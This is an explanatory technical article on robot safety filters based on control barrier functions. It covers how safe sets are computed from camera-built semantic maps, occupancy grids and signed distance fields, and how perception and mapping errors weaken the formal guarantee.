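# Robot safe sets built from perceived scenes and open-vocabulary semantic maps

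## What a barrier-based safety filter guarantees when the unsafe set is known

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's motors and the source of its commands, such as a person with a joystick, a route planner or a learned policy. It changes the requested action, called the nominal command, as little as possible so that the robot meets a safety constraint. The constraint comes from a safe set, which contains the permitted robot states. All other states form the unsafe set.

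For most of the history of control barrier functions, engineers defined the safe set by hand, for example by requiring a robot to stay outside a circle around an obstacle or a car to keep a minimum gap to the one in front. That doesn't work in a house or warehouse where nobody knows beforehand what is standing where, so researchers have begun to compute the set from cameras and learned models while the robot runs. *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) does this for a drone, using a scene model made of many small coloured ellipsoids fitted to images. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) first uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both images and text, to identify hazards in view, such as the floor around a wet-floor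 sign. Both systems then apply a control barrier function, a tool from control theory. Its guarantee is easiest to understand in the older setting, where the engineer's description of the unsafe set is correct.

### States, dynamics and the safe set

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one instant: its position, perhaps its heading and velocity. The command u is what the controller gets to choose. Barrier methods mostly work with control-affine dynamics, which have the form

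ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The drift f gives the motion that happens with no command at all, and g describes how the command acts on the state. "Affine" means that u enters only by multiplication with g(x), never squared or inside a sine, and this keeps the later optimisation simple. A robot that follows velocity commands instantly has no drift, so ẋ = u. A drone that takes acceleration commands does have drift, since it keeps moving at its current velocity when the command is zero.

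A barrier function h assigns each robot state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a round obstacle, *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) defines h as the distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's radius, which is the clearance in metres.

A barrier-based safety filter guarantees forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the standard overview of the field, defines safety as forward invariance. Whether the property holds depends on both the robot and its particular controller. A weaker property, controlled invariance, requires only that some controller could keep the robot in the set.

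### The barrier condition

In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo worked out when a set is forward invariant for a system without inputs. Under mild conditions on h, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. This condition works well for checking invariance but is awkward to use for control, because a controller that intervenes only at the boundary has to switch abruptly and can chatter there. Some later work required that h never decrease anywhere, which would stop a robot from ever moving closer to an obstacle.

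Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted a condition between the two:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0; α(h) is often a constant times h. The clearance may shrink, but the maximum permitted rate falls with the clearance and reaches zero at the boundary.

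If a velocity-controlled robot approaches a wall with α(h) = 0.5h per second, where h is its clearance, it may move at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away and up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. If it starts at 1 m and always moves at the maximum allowed speed, its clearance after t seconds is e^(−0.5t) m. This gives 0.37 m after two seconds, 0.14 m after four and about 7 mm after ten, and the clearance never reaches zero. Any motion that starts at 1 m and satisfies the condition keeps at least this much clearance at every moment. This comparison is the core of the proof.

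The condition also applies outside the safe set, where it requires the robot to move back toward the boundary. If a gust or a modelling error has pushed the robot 0.2 m past the boundary, so that h = −0.2, the inequality requires ḣ ≥ 0.1, and the robot must back out at 0.1 m/s or faster. Ames and colleagues describe this as a practical advantage in their 2019 overview, since noise will sometimes push a real robot out of its safe set.

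The theorem requires h to be a control barrier function, meaning that at every state in the region of interest, some available command satisfies the inequality. Any controller that always picks such a command, and whose output is Lipschitz continuous (it does not change too abruptly with the state), then makes the safe set forward invariant. Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded and some Lipschitz continuous controller keeps the robot inside it, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some choice of α. In principle, then, the condition does not exclude any such set that a controller could maintain.

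### The filter program

To build a filter, one picks the command closest to the nominal one among those that satisfy the inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left-hand side of the constraint is ḣ written out, where the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest. The constraint is linear in u because the dynamics are control-affine. Since the objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

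With one obstacle and a velocity-controlled robot, the filter has a closed-form solution, given by Molnar and colleagues, so it needs no solver. Let n be the unit vector pointing from the obstacle to the robot. If the nominal velocity already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter adds just enough velocity along n to satisfy it. With the same α as before and a nominal velocity of 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 m/s at 1 m of clearance and to 0.1 m/s at 0.2 m. The sideways velocity does not change in either case, so the robot tends to slide around the obstacle instead of stopping.

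A large constant in α lets the robot approach quickly but requires hard braking late, while a small one slows the robot far from anything dangerous. The magnitude of h does not, in general, measure how safe a state is. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) prove in *On the Degree of Safety* that one can change a valid barrier function's value and gradient arbitrarily at any finite number of interior points and still have a valid barrier function for the same set. Only the sign of h carries over from one valid choice to another. When h is a distance, its magnitude is meaningful because it is a distance, not because h is a barrier function.

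### Robots with momentum

Few real robots reach a commanded velocity instantly. If the command u is instead an acceleration and h depends only on position, then ḣ is minus the robot's current closing speed. No command can change that speed instantly, so u does not appear in the inequality. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filtering, notes that even unlimited actuation does not help here.

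The usual remedy is to differentiate once more. Define a second function h₂ = ḣ + γ₁h, which is non-negative exactly when the robot obeys the old speed limit, and impose the barrier condition on that: ḣ₂ ≥ −γ₂h₂. Written out, this becomes

ḧ + (γ₁ + γ₂)ḣ + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0

and the acceleration appears in ḧ, so the filter has something to choose again. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, extend the construction to systems that need further derivatives.

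The second-order filter gives a smaller guarantee. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) uses the example of an object approaching a wall and stresses that the filter keeps invariant only the states where both h and h₂ are non-negative, so the safe distance depends on speed. With γ₁ = 0.5 per second, the guarantee covers a robot 1 m from the boundary and closing at 0.4 m/s, but not one at the same spot closing at 2 m/s, even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

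Another option is to keep the simple velocity filter and rely on a lower-level controller to track the velocity it outputs. Molnar and colleagues prove that this works if the tracking error decays faster than α lets the robot approach the boundary, and if the initial error is small enough relative to the initial clearance. In their simulation, a robot with inertia steering past two obstacles stayed safe with α set to 0.1 or 0.2 per second and violated the constraint at 0.5 and 1. The worked example also used 0.5, which is safe for a robot that follows velocity commands perfectly.

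### Limited actuators

The discussion so far assumed that the filter could command any acceleration, but real motors have limits. A robot moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 2 m at 2 m/s and 1 m/s². If that robot is 1 m from a wall and moving towards it, it will hit the wall even though its current position is permitted. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with bounded inputs, a safe set may contain states from which every admissible command eventually leads to a violation. From such a state, the quadratic program will at some point have no solution, leaving the filter's output undefined.

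A candidate barrier function can be written down from geometry alone, but it is valid only if a feasible command exists everywhere on the claimed set under the true actuator limits. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that published work often skips this check. Kim simulated a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten fixed circular obstacles, with 100 random trials per setting. With both gains of the second-order condition at 1 or 2 per second, the robot never collided at any speed limit from 1 to 5 m/s. With both gains at 5 per second and a speed limit of 3 m/s, it collided in 82% of trials. Kim notes that a collision proves a setting invalid, but zero collisions do not prove it valid.

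The same experiments show why a common demonstration, a velocity-controlled robot avoiding fixed obstacles, is weak evidence for a barrier filter. Such a robot can always stop, and in Kim's tests it never collided, whether it used a barrier filter or a naive rule that only kept it from being in an obstacle at the next time step. On an acceleration-controlled robot, the naive rule led to collisions in 87–93% of trials. When obstacles move, stopping may not be enough even for a velocity-controlled robot, because h can fall while the robot stands still. In a separate test with 20 moving obstacles and a velocity-controlled robot, adding the filter to a learned policy cut collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% of 500 episodes, which is far from a guarantee of safety. Kim attributes this to two causes. Several constraints at once can become incompatible under limited actuation, and a computer updates the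 command at intervals while the theorem assumes continuous control.

Constraints can conflict even when no obstacle is moving. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show that for linear systems, constraints that act on the command along the same direction reduce to one lower and one upper bound on a single number. The program is infeasible if the lower bound exceeds the upper or if the actuators cannot reach any value between them.

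When the program fails, the reason matters. Lin and colleagues separate two cases. In one, a controller could keep the robot in the set but the engineer picked a poor h or α, and a better choice repairs the problem. In the other, the set itself contains hopeless states and no tuning will help. They simulate a robot in a corridor that starts too fast. Doubling the gain when the program first became infeasible restored a solution only for a while, and the robot left the corridor anyway, as it did under full braking from the very start. The repair there is to shrink the set by subtracting the stopping distance from the clearance:

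h = clearance − v²/(2a), with v the speed towards the wall

For more complicated robots, the stopping distance has no such simple formula. The 2019 overview instead describes choosing an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and letting h be the smallest clearance the robot would reach if it began that manoeuvre now. A related method, the backup barrier function, starts from a small set that a simple controller can certainly keep the robot inside, and enlarges that set at run time. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) explains that this method restores a feasible command under the input limits, and that finding the small set is usually much easier than verifying the large one.

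### What the theorem takes for granted

The guarantee is conditional on five things.

1. The dynamics f and g describe the real robot. Under a bounded disturbance a suitably designed filter can still keep a set invariant, but it is a relaxed version of the original one, as *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows.
2. The controller knows the state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that much of the literature assumes perfect measurements, while a real robot has only an estimate.
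3. A feasible command exists at every state in the set, within the actuators' limits, and the filter's output varies smoothly enough for the theorem to apply.
4. The robot starts inside the set. For a second-order condition that means the smaller, speed-dependent set.
5. The function h is correct, so that h is non-negative only where the robot really is safe.

The fifth condition hardly needs stating for a hand-drawn obstacle, but it becomes the weak point when h comes from a map. Ravichandran and colleagues note that barrier methods traditionally assume a known and fixed h. Their system builds h from noisy perception as the robot moves, so they have to assume that no update of h reclassifies the robot's current position as unsafe. Chen and colleagues state their drone's guarantee with respect to the geometry of the reconstructed scene, and they acknowledge a small gap between that geometry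 and the real one. The proof holds for any valid h the filter receives and does not refer to the physical obstacles. It therefore shows that the perceived safe set, computed from the robot's current map, stays invariant, even if a chair is missing from that map.

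## How camera images become a labelled three-dimensional map

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety filter for a robot arm that, among other things, stops the arm from carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The filter needs the laptop's location and the information that it is a laptop. Both come from a semantic map, a spatial map whose points, cells or objects carry labels or other information about what they are. Errors can arise at several points between the camera and the filter, leaving an object missing from the map, in the wrong place or under the wrong name.

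For each scene, Brunke and colleagues recorded roughly 50 to 200 RGB-D images, which are colour images with a distance measurement at each pixel. Software estimated where the camera was for each image by combining the images with motion-sensor readings. Nothing in the scenes moved except what the arm moved.

### Masks and embeddings

The first step is segmentation, which assigns image pixels to objects. Brunke and colleagues use Segment Anything, a model that outlines regions that look like separate objects but does not name them. For the laptop, it should return a mask, the set of pixels the laptop covers.

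If the model returns no mask in any frame, the laptop never enters the object map, and the filter has nothing to avoid. Small objects are the most likely to be missed. *OVI-MAP* (2026), which builds such maps while the camera moves, lists small and visually complex objects as a weak point because its method depends on the quality of the image segmentation. Systems that segment only the classes they are given can also miss objects whose class is left off the list. Ravichandran and colleagues have a vision-language model list the relevant classes first. In one simulated hospital run, it listed the floor, a trash can and a table but left out a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image, so the sign was never segmented.

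Next, the image half of CLIP turns the image crop around each mask into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP is a pair of neural networks trained so that a picture and a phrase describing it produce similar embeddings. At this point the laptop has an embedding but no name. The crop usually contains some background, which can contaminate the embedding. For example, the embedding of a laptop on a wooden table can partly represent the table. *OVI-MAP* also identifies this problem, along with the more basic problem that current models align pictures and text only weakly, which makes some labels ambiguous even when the mask is good.

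### From pixels to points in space

To place the mask in space, the software needs the depth d of each pixel and the geometry of the camera. Ravichandran and colleagues give the standard formula for a pixel in column u and row v:

x = d(u − c_x)/f_x, y = d(v − c_y)/f_y, z = d

Here c_x and c_y mark the image centre, and f_x and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels. The camera on their Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, has a focal length of 552 pixels and an image centre at (320, 240). A pixel at (458, 309) with a depth of 4 m therefore lies 1 m to the right of the camera's axis, 0.5 m below it and 4 m ahead. If the depth reading is 10% too large, all three coordinates grow by 10%, and the point moves about 42 cm farther along the same line of sight.

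The software then uses the camera's estimated pose (its position and orientation) to move the point into a map frame shared by all images. An orientation error of 1° shifts a point 4 m away by 7 cm, and an error of 3° shifts it by 21 cm. At half a metre, a typical distance on a tabletop, a 1° error shifts the point by less than 1 cm. A mobile robot therefore needs more accurate pose estimates than a tabletop arm to achieve the same map accuracy.

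Depth readings are often poor. Spot's depth camera gives noisy, sparse readings, so Ravichandran and colleagues predict a smooth depth image with a neural network and scale it to match the sensor. They discard everything beyond 7 m, where the estimates degrade, and everything within 3 m, where obstacles fill the view and leave the vision-language model without context. As a result, the robot's map of its immediate surroundings contains only what it saw from farther away. The system in *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no depth sensor. Instead, a network predicts a 3D point for every pixel from ordinary colour images.

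Inaccurate mask edges also cause errors. If the laptop's mask extends a few pixels past its outline, those pixels take their depth from the wall behind, and the map labels part of the wall as laptop. Clustering can remove these stray points if they are far enough from the laptop's other points.

### Matching one object across many views

After the first frame, the map contains part of a laptop. The second frame also shows part of a laptop, and the software must determine whether it is the same one. Brunke and colleagues use the procedure from *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023), which compares each new detection with the mapped objects it overlaps and adds two scores. The geometric score is the share of the detection's points that lie within 2.5 cm of a point in the mapped object. The semantic score is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (1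 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). The detection joins the object with the highest total if that total exceeds 1.1. Otherwise it starts a new object.

Suppose a second view of the laptop has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first, which gives a semantic score of 0.9. If 30% of its points have a close neighbour, the total is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and the two views merge. If a pose error places the flat laptop 3 cm above its earlier position, no point has a neighbour within 2.5 cm. The total is at most 1, however similar the embeddings are, so the map ends up with a second laptop above the first.

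The opposite error is merging two separate objects. If a cup stands on a book and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the semantic score is 0.8. If 35% of the cup's points also lie within 2.5 cm of the book, the total is 1.15, and the cup is merged into the book. *OpenLex3D* (Kassab, Morin et al., 2025), a benchmark for open-vocabulary maps, found that methods that combine image segments into 3D objects tend to merge small ones, which then get the wrong label.

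For a safety filter, a duplicate object is usually a milder mistake than a bad merge, since it only adds an extra obstacle. If a cup is wrongly merged into another object, its points stay in the map, so the robot can still avoid hitting it, but rules about cups no longer apply to it.

When the software matches a detection to an object, it adds the detection's points to the object's cloud, thins the cloud, and updates the object's embedding as a running average over all of that object's detections. After 50 good views, one bad embedding has a weight of 1/51 in that average.

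### Choosing a name

Brunke and colleagues then label each object, such as the laptop, by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the 200 category names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scans. Each object gets the name whose embedding is most similar to its own.

CLIP is open-vocabulary, so it can score any phrase, but this last step limits the system to a fixed list of 200 categories. An object outside the list gets the name of the closest category, however low the score, because there is no "none of these" option. A large language model then determines which arrangements are dangerous, for instance whether a cup may pass above the object. Because it works from the object's name rather than its picture, it is unlikely to catch a wrong label.

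Gu and colleagues avoid the fixed list by passing the ten best views of each object to a vision-language model and having a second model condense its captions into one, which can contain any words. The captioning happens only after the robot has finished recording. Kassab and colleagues use longer lists of 1,000 to 3,000 words to score maps. They argue that short lists inflate a system's score because the system can choose only among valid answers.

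### Four ways to combine repeated looks

A robot that maps while it drives sees the same spot many times, and the views often conflict. Brunke and colleagues average embeddings over whole objects. Four other designs show how much the rule for fusing views matters.

Zhang and colleagues store one label and one vote weight for each mapped point. A new frame that agrees with the label adds its confidence to the weight, and a frame that disagrees subtracts it. The label changes only when the weight becomes negative. A label with a weight of 5 survives five contrary frames of confidence 1, which reduce the weight to 0, and changes on the sixth. At the 10 frames per second of their robot experiments, that takes 0.6 seconds. The published rule does not cap the weight, however, so a point that the robot has watched steadily for a minute would need another minute of contrary frames. The confidence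 rates the tracker's match between two pixels, not the segmentation network's label, so a clearly matched pixel counts fully even when its label is a wild guess.

Before computing distances, the system can also drop regions whose label is not on a list of safety-relevant classes. If a low box is mislabelled "floor" and "floor" is not on the list, the distance calculation leaves out the box.

Ravichandran and colleagues store two counts in each 0.2 m floor cell of their map, rather than class names. One counts points from regions judged safe, and the other counts points from regions judged unsafe. The cell belongs to the safe set if the safe share is at least 0.5. A cell with 6 safe and 4 unsafe points has a safe share of 0.6 and is included, which is correct if the unsafe points are noise but wrong if they come from the edge of a real hazard that covers less than half of the cell. Close views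 also count for more than distant ones. An upright surface facing the camera gives about three times as many points from 4 m as from 7 m, so one view from 4 m can cancel three from 7 m.

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, keep a probability for every class in every cell. Bayes' rule can update such probabilities. For example, a cell might start at 0.6 for tree, 0.3 for person and 0.1 for free space before a new frame gives the reading "person". If the camera gives that reading 70% of the time for a person, 20% for a tree and 10% for free space, the new probabilities are 0.62 for person, 0.35 for tree and 0.03 for free space. The cell still records how likely a tree is, which a single label with a weight would not. But the new probabilities depend on the assumed 70, 20 and 10%, and Sundarsingh and colleagues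 stress that real sensor models are inaccurate, so the results are not true probabilities. Repeated readings make this worse if the update treats each frame as independent evidence. When a "tree" reading is 3.5 times as likely from a tree as from a person, five in a row multiply the odds of tree over person by about 525, even if the robot took all five from the same spot with a branch in the way.

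*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stores one embedding per map cell and no label. The software assigns labels later by comparing the embeddings with the robot's current vocabulary. If someone adds "bathtub" to the vocabulary, the robot can find bathtubs in places it has already mapped without returning to them. However, each new view of a cell overwrites the previous embedding, so even after fifty sharp frames, a single blurred one can leave the cell with a poor embedding until the robot sees it again. To compensate, *CoSMO* considers a calibrated set of plausible labels instead of only the best match.

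Suppose a robot sees a patch as plain floor for 20 frames, and later frames show a spill. If each frame has confidence 1 and contributes the same number of points, and the Bayesian map starts with equal odds and treats all classes alike, the first three rules all switch the label from floor to spill on the 21st spill frame. The stored embedding changes on the first spill frame, which is good if the spill is real but bad if the frame was a glitch.

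The three slow rules give different results when a third label appears. Suppose a point is labelled "floor" in 20 frames, then "spill" in 12, then "rug" in 9. The vote weight falls to −1 on the last frame, so the point's label changes to "rug", which has the least support. The Bayesian map still labels it "floor". In the counting map, the result depends on whether rugs are safe to drive on. If they are, the cell has 29 safe frames and 12 unsafe ones, so it passes.

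### How often the maps are wrong

Most mapping papers report mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the volume or area that both the map and the ground truth assign to it, divided by the volume or area that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes, and a perfect map scores 100.

*GEM-Occ* (2026), which presents an indoor mapping system with a fixed class list, shows how this score reacts to errors in pose and depth:

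| Added error | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 46.70 |
| Camera position off by 0.1 m | 40.33 |
| Camera position off by 0.2 m | 34.54 |
| Heading off by 5° | 39.25 |
| Heading off by 10° | 31.57 |
| Depth noise of 5% | 42.78 |
| Depth noise of 10% | 31.16 |

A position error of ten centimetres, which is not large for a moving robot, lowers the map's score by more than six points. Depth noise of 5% damages the shapes more than the labels, and the score for which cells are occupied, ignoring labels, falls from 53.80 to 44.64. These results are for static rooms, and the system is given its camera poses instead of estimating them.

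*LISA-3D* (2025) tests a model that finds an object from a written description and reconstructs it in 3D. Raising the depth noise from 1 cm to 3 cm lowers the mIoU from 24.8 to 23.5, and raising the pose error from 1° and 1 cm to 3° and 3 cm lowers it from 24.5 to 22.2. These drops are small because the score is already low at the lower noise levels, which suggests that something other than noise is the main bottleneck. Glass, heavy occlusion and moving objects remain hard for this method because it assumes that every view shows the same rigid surface.

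To check the labels rather than the shapes, Gu and colleagues asked three people to judge each caption in their maps of simulated rooms, and counted a caption as right if two agreed. About 71% were right, ranging from 65% to 78% by room, and each room's map had up to five duplicates. Most wrong captions came from the captioning model, LLaVA, which is now old, so a current model would probably do better. Labels were still often wrong in 30 trials by Wang and colleagues with a four-legged robot, where the best-matching label for an obstacle was right 58.06% of the time. Their vocabulary was unusually hard and included "comic book", "toy" and "Iron Man".

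Progress on standard benchmarks has been steady but modest. *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026) improves mIoU by 3.46% and 2.55% over the previous best system on two indoor datasets, excluding walls, floors and ceilings. The method also collects evidence against objects. In one example, the detector mistook a plastic bag for a pillow, and the map later dropped the pillow because further views did not support it. A real object that the detector keeps missing could presumably be removed the same way.

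None of these scores measures how often the segmenter fails to produce a mask. The closest is Kassab and colleagues' category for points in the true scene that have no counterpart in the map, but it combines missed masks with depth errors. Ravichandran and colleagues sort failures by cause, and errors in locating the hazards caused 1.7% of their simulated trials and 9.0% of their real-robot trials to fail.

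An average over cells can also hide an error in a cell that matters. Sundarsingh and colleagues used a much stricter test, which counts a map as correct only if every cell the robot has observed is labelled correctly at every step of the drive. When they gave each cell its most probable label, the maps passed in 10.17% of their simulated test environments. Most failures of the planner that used these maps involved partly hidden objects, such as a person behind trees, where the map labelled the person's cell "tree". The robot had to stay 4 m away from people but only 0.5 m from trees, so it had already come too close by the time it detected the person.

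## Safe sets from occupancy grids and distance fields

At each control step, a safety filter needs the value and gradient of the barrier function h at the robot's position, both of which come from the map. The gradient points away from danger. Methods usually get both by computing the distance from every place in the map to the nearest obstacle. Most of these methods treat all obstacles alike, but Zhang and colleagues use object labels to enlarge or delete obstacles before computing the distances.

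### From occupied cells to a speed limit

An occupancy grid stores in each cell the probability that there is an obstacle there. *OGM-CBF* (Raja, Prágr and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold to classify each cell as occupied or free. If the threshold is 0.5, cells at 0.51 and 0.99 both become occupied, and a cell at 0.49 becomes free. *Safety-Critical Planning and Control for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) defines a cell as occupied even if an obstacle covers only part of it, so coarse cells make obstacles look larger than they are.

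Software then computes a signed distance field, which holds the distance d from each cell to the nearest occupied one, with a negative sign inside obstacles. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) gives two properties that make this field convenient for a filter. The value changes by at most one metre for each metre the robot moves, and the gradient, wherever it exists, is the unit vector n pointing away from the closest point of the obstacle.

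Setting h = d − r, where r is the robot's radius plus any extra clearance, turns the barrier condition for a velocity-controlled robot into

n·u ≥ −α(d − r)

For a wall 0.8 m straight ahead and r = 0.3 m, h is 0.5 m, and α turns that into a speed limit as before. The constraint is the same as for a hand-drawn round obstacle, except that the filter looks up d and n in the map, so one constraint covers any number of obstacles of any shape.

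Many systems instead widen every occupied cell by r, which roboticists call inflation, and then treat the robot as a point. Raja and colleagues inflated obstacles by 0.35 m for a warehouse robot and by 2.1 m for a simulated car.

### Errors from the grid

A grid stores distances only at cell centres, so the filter interpolates between them when the robot is elsewhere. It estimates the gradient by finite differences, subtracting the distances on either side of a cell and dividing by the gap between them. An acceleration-controlled robot also needs second derivatives, and estimating them amplifies small errors in the distances. On a 5 cm grid, a 1 cm error in one stored distance can shift the estimated second derivative by 8 per metre. At 0.5 m/s, that changes the acceleration the constraint requires by 2 m/s².

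The accuracy of a distance field also depends on how software builds it. *Voxblox*, a mapping system for small drones (Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), starts from a truncated signed distance field. Each cell in a short band around a surface stores its distance to that surface along the camera's line of sight, and cells outside the band store nothing. Averaging over many frames smooths out sensor noise. But the distance along the line of sight is never shorter than the true distance and is usually longer. If the line meets a wall at 30°, a cell 0.2 m in front of the wall along that line is only 0.1 m from it. Assuming a uniform spread of viewing angles, Oleynikova and colleagues calculated an average overestimate of 30% from a single view.

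They therefore took these values only from a band one cell wide at the surface, and computed the rest by stepping outward from cell to cell. Stepping along rows, columns and diagonals is fast but overestimates distances by up to about 8%, so a wall 2 m away can appear 2.16 m away. To compensate for the various errors, they recommended enlarging the robot's bounding box by 8.5% plus 0.3 of a cell width.

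Large cells can also erase thin parts. In one reconstruction of a life-sized fibreglass cow, simple averaging on a coarse grid removed the rear legs. A filter using that map would let a robot drive into them. A better weighting of the measurements preserved more of the shape.

### Where the nearest obstacle switches

The distance field has a ridge halfway between two walls. The gradient points away from the nearer wall on either side of the ridge and does not exist on the ridge. The standard invariance theorem requires a differentiable h, so it does not apply there.

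When a robot is in a corner with no clearance left to either wall, a filter that uses the gradient for only one wall has a constraint that allows motion straight into the other. Kamaldar (2026), in *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions*, points out that enforcing one selected gradient does not by itself guarantee safety, and proves that enforcing a constraint for every nearest or nearly nearest obstacle does. A plain distance field stores only the smallest distance, so the filter has to use the map again to construct the second constraint.

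Restricting motion toward only the nearest obstacle does little harm when the robot has enough clearance. If one wall is 0.50 m ahead and another is 0.51 m to the left, the filter restricts only forward motion. If the robot moves left at 1 m/s, the left wall becomes the nearest after 1 cm. If the command updates ten times a second, the robot travels at most another 10 cm before the constraint switches to the left wall.

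Finite differences don't remove the problem. Paudel, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots*, argue that the barrier condition holds at every cell because a finite difference exists at every cell, but that difference can be wrong. At a cell exactly midway between two walls, the distance values on either side are equal, so the estimated gradient is zero and the constraint becomes 0 ≥ −α(h), which every velocity satisfies as long as h is positive. Their drone flew at no more than 0.2 m/s and received ten commands a second, so it could move only about 2 cm between commands.

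One can also replace the distance with a smoother function. Bartelt, Kaypak and colleagues (2026) do this for convex polyhedra in *Hölder Signed Distance* and note that kinks in the ordinary distance can lead to very large or very noisy commands. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, start from an occupancy map and solve Poisson's equation, Δh = f, in the free space, with f negative and h = 0 on every obstacle surface. The solution is positive throughout free space and smooth if f is smooth, though the theory assumes that the software has rounded off sharp corners. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) uses the same idea in three dimensions for robot arms.

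In a corridor 2 m wide with f = −1, the solution at a distance x from one wall is h = x(2 − x)/2, and its slope falls smoothly from 1 at the wall to 0 in the middle. But h is no longer a distance, so the speed limit near a wall depends on the rest of the room. With α(h) = 0.5h, a robot 0.5 m from the wall may approach it at 0.38 m/s in this corridor and at 0.29 m/s in one twice as wide.

### Barriers from grids and raw points

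Most wheeled robots can't move sideways, and this causes trouble for a barrier that depends only on distance. Turning on the spot does not change the distance to an obstacle, so the turn rate does not appear in the constraint and the filter can only slow the robot down. Raja and colleagues add a term for the robot's heading:

h = d + l_s + l_a (p̂·∇d)

Here p̂ is the unit vector along the robot's heading, and l_s and l_a are constants. With their usual values of −0.25 and 0.25, the robot must keep 0.5 m from an inflated obstacle directly ahead, 0.25 m from one directly to its side, and no extra distance from one directly behind it.

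The heading term fails when the robot squarely faces a flat wall, because a small turn in either direction then makes no difference to first order. In a simulated U-shaped obstacle, the robot stopped and stayed there. Raja and colleagues solved this by adding constraints from two blurred, coarser copies of the distance field, whose gradients pointed in slightly different directions. The robot then found its way around the obstacle.

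The main benefit of a grid is that it can retain obstacles after they leave the camera's view. Raja and colleagues simulated a car with a forward camera with a 60° field of view, starting it from 19 positions in each of two scenes. With a persistent map, the car avoided every obstacle. When the map contained only the current view, it succeeded in 84% of runs in the scene with widely spaced obstacles and 37% in the tighter one. It often failed because it steered away from one obstacle into another that had just left the camera's view. The proof assumes that the scene does not change after the robot has seen it, and the grid holds no labels, so a person and a cardboard box get the same clearance.

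In *Sailing Through Point Clouds*, Dai, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2024) build the barrier directly from laser scans, without a grid. They enclose the robot in an ellipsoid and compute the factor by which it must be scaled to touch each scan point. A factor above 1 means the point is outside the ellipsoid. The barrier for one point is the squared factor minus a constant β of at least 1, and the barrier for the whole cloud is a smooth approximation of the minimum of these barriers over all points.

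Their approximation errs in the unsafe direction because it is never smaller than the true minimum. It equals −δ ln of the average of e^(−h_j/δ) over the N points, where h_j is the barrier for point j, and it can exceed the minimum by almost δ ln N. With δ = 0.01 and a thin pole that returns one point out of 1,024, the value is about 0.07 too high. If β is 1 and the ellipsoid extends 0.5 m forward, as on their four-legged robot, the pole can get almost 2 cm inside the ellipsoid before h reaches zero. A slightly larger β covers this, but the required increase grows with δ and the number of points.

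The method works on each scan directly, which avoids the delay and rounding of a grid but loses the grid's memory of earlier scans and the averaging that suppresses noise. Dai and colleagues assume that outliers have already been removed and that every remaining point is an obstacle. A stray reading therefore becomes a phantom obstacle, and without labels the filter cannot treat a dog differently from a ball.

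### One distance field with labels built in

Zhang and colleagues put the labels into the field itself. Their system reconstructs the scene from a single colour camera and settles each mapped point's label by a running vote. The labels come from EfficientViT, a segmentation network with a fixed list of classes. The system then builds the barrier in these steps:

1. It fuses the points from successive frames into a truncated signed distance field, weighting each by the confidence of its match, and marks the cells at the surface as occupied.
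2. It looks up the label of each occupied cell. If the label is on a list of obstacle classes, the cell stays. Otherwise the system can drop it.
3. It inflates each remaining cell by a margin that depends on its class.
4. It computes one ordinary distance field from the inflated cells and sets h equal to the distance.

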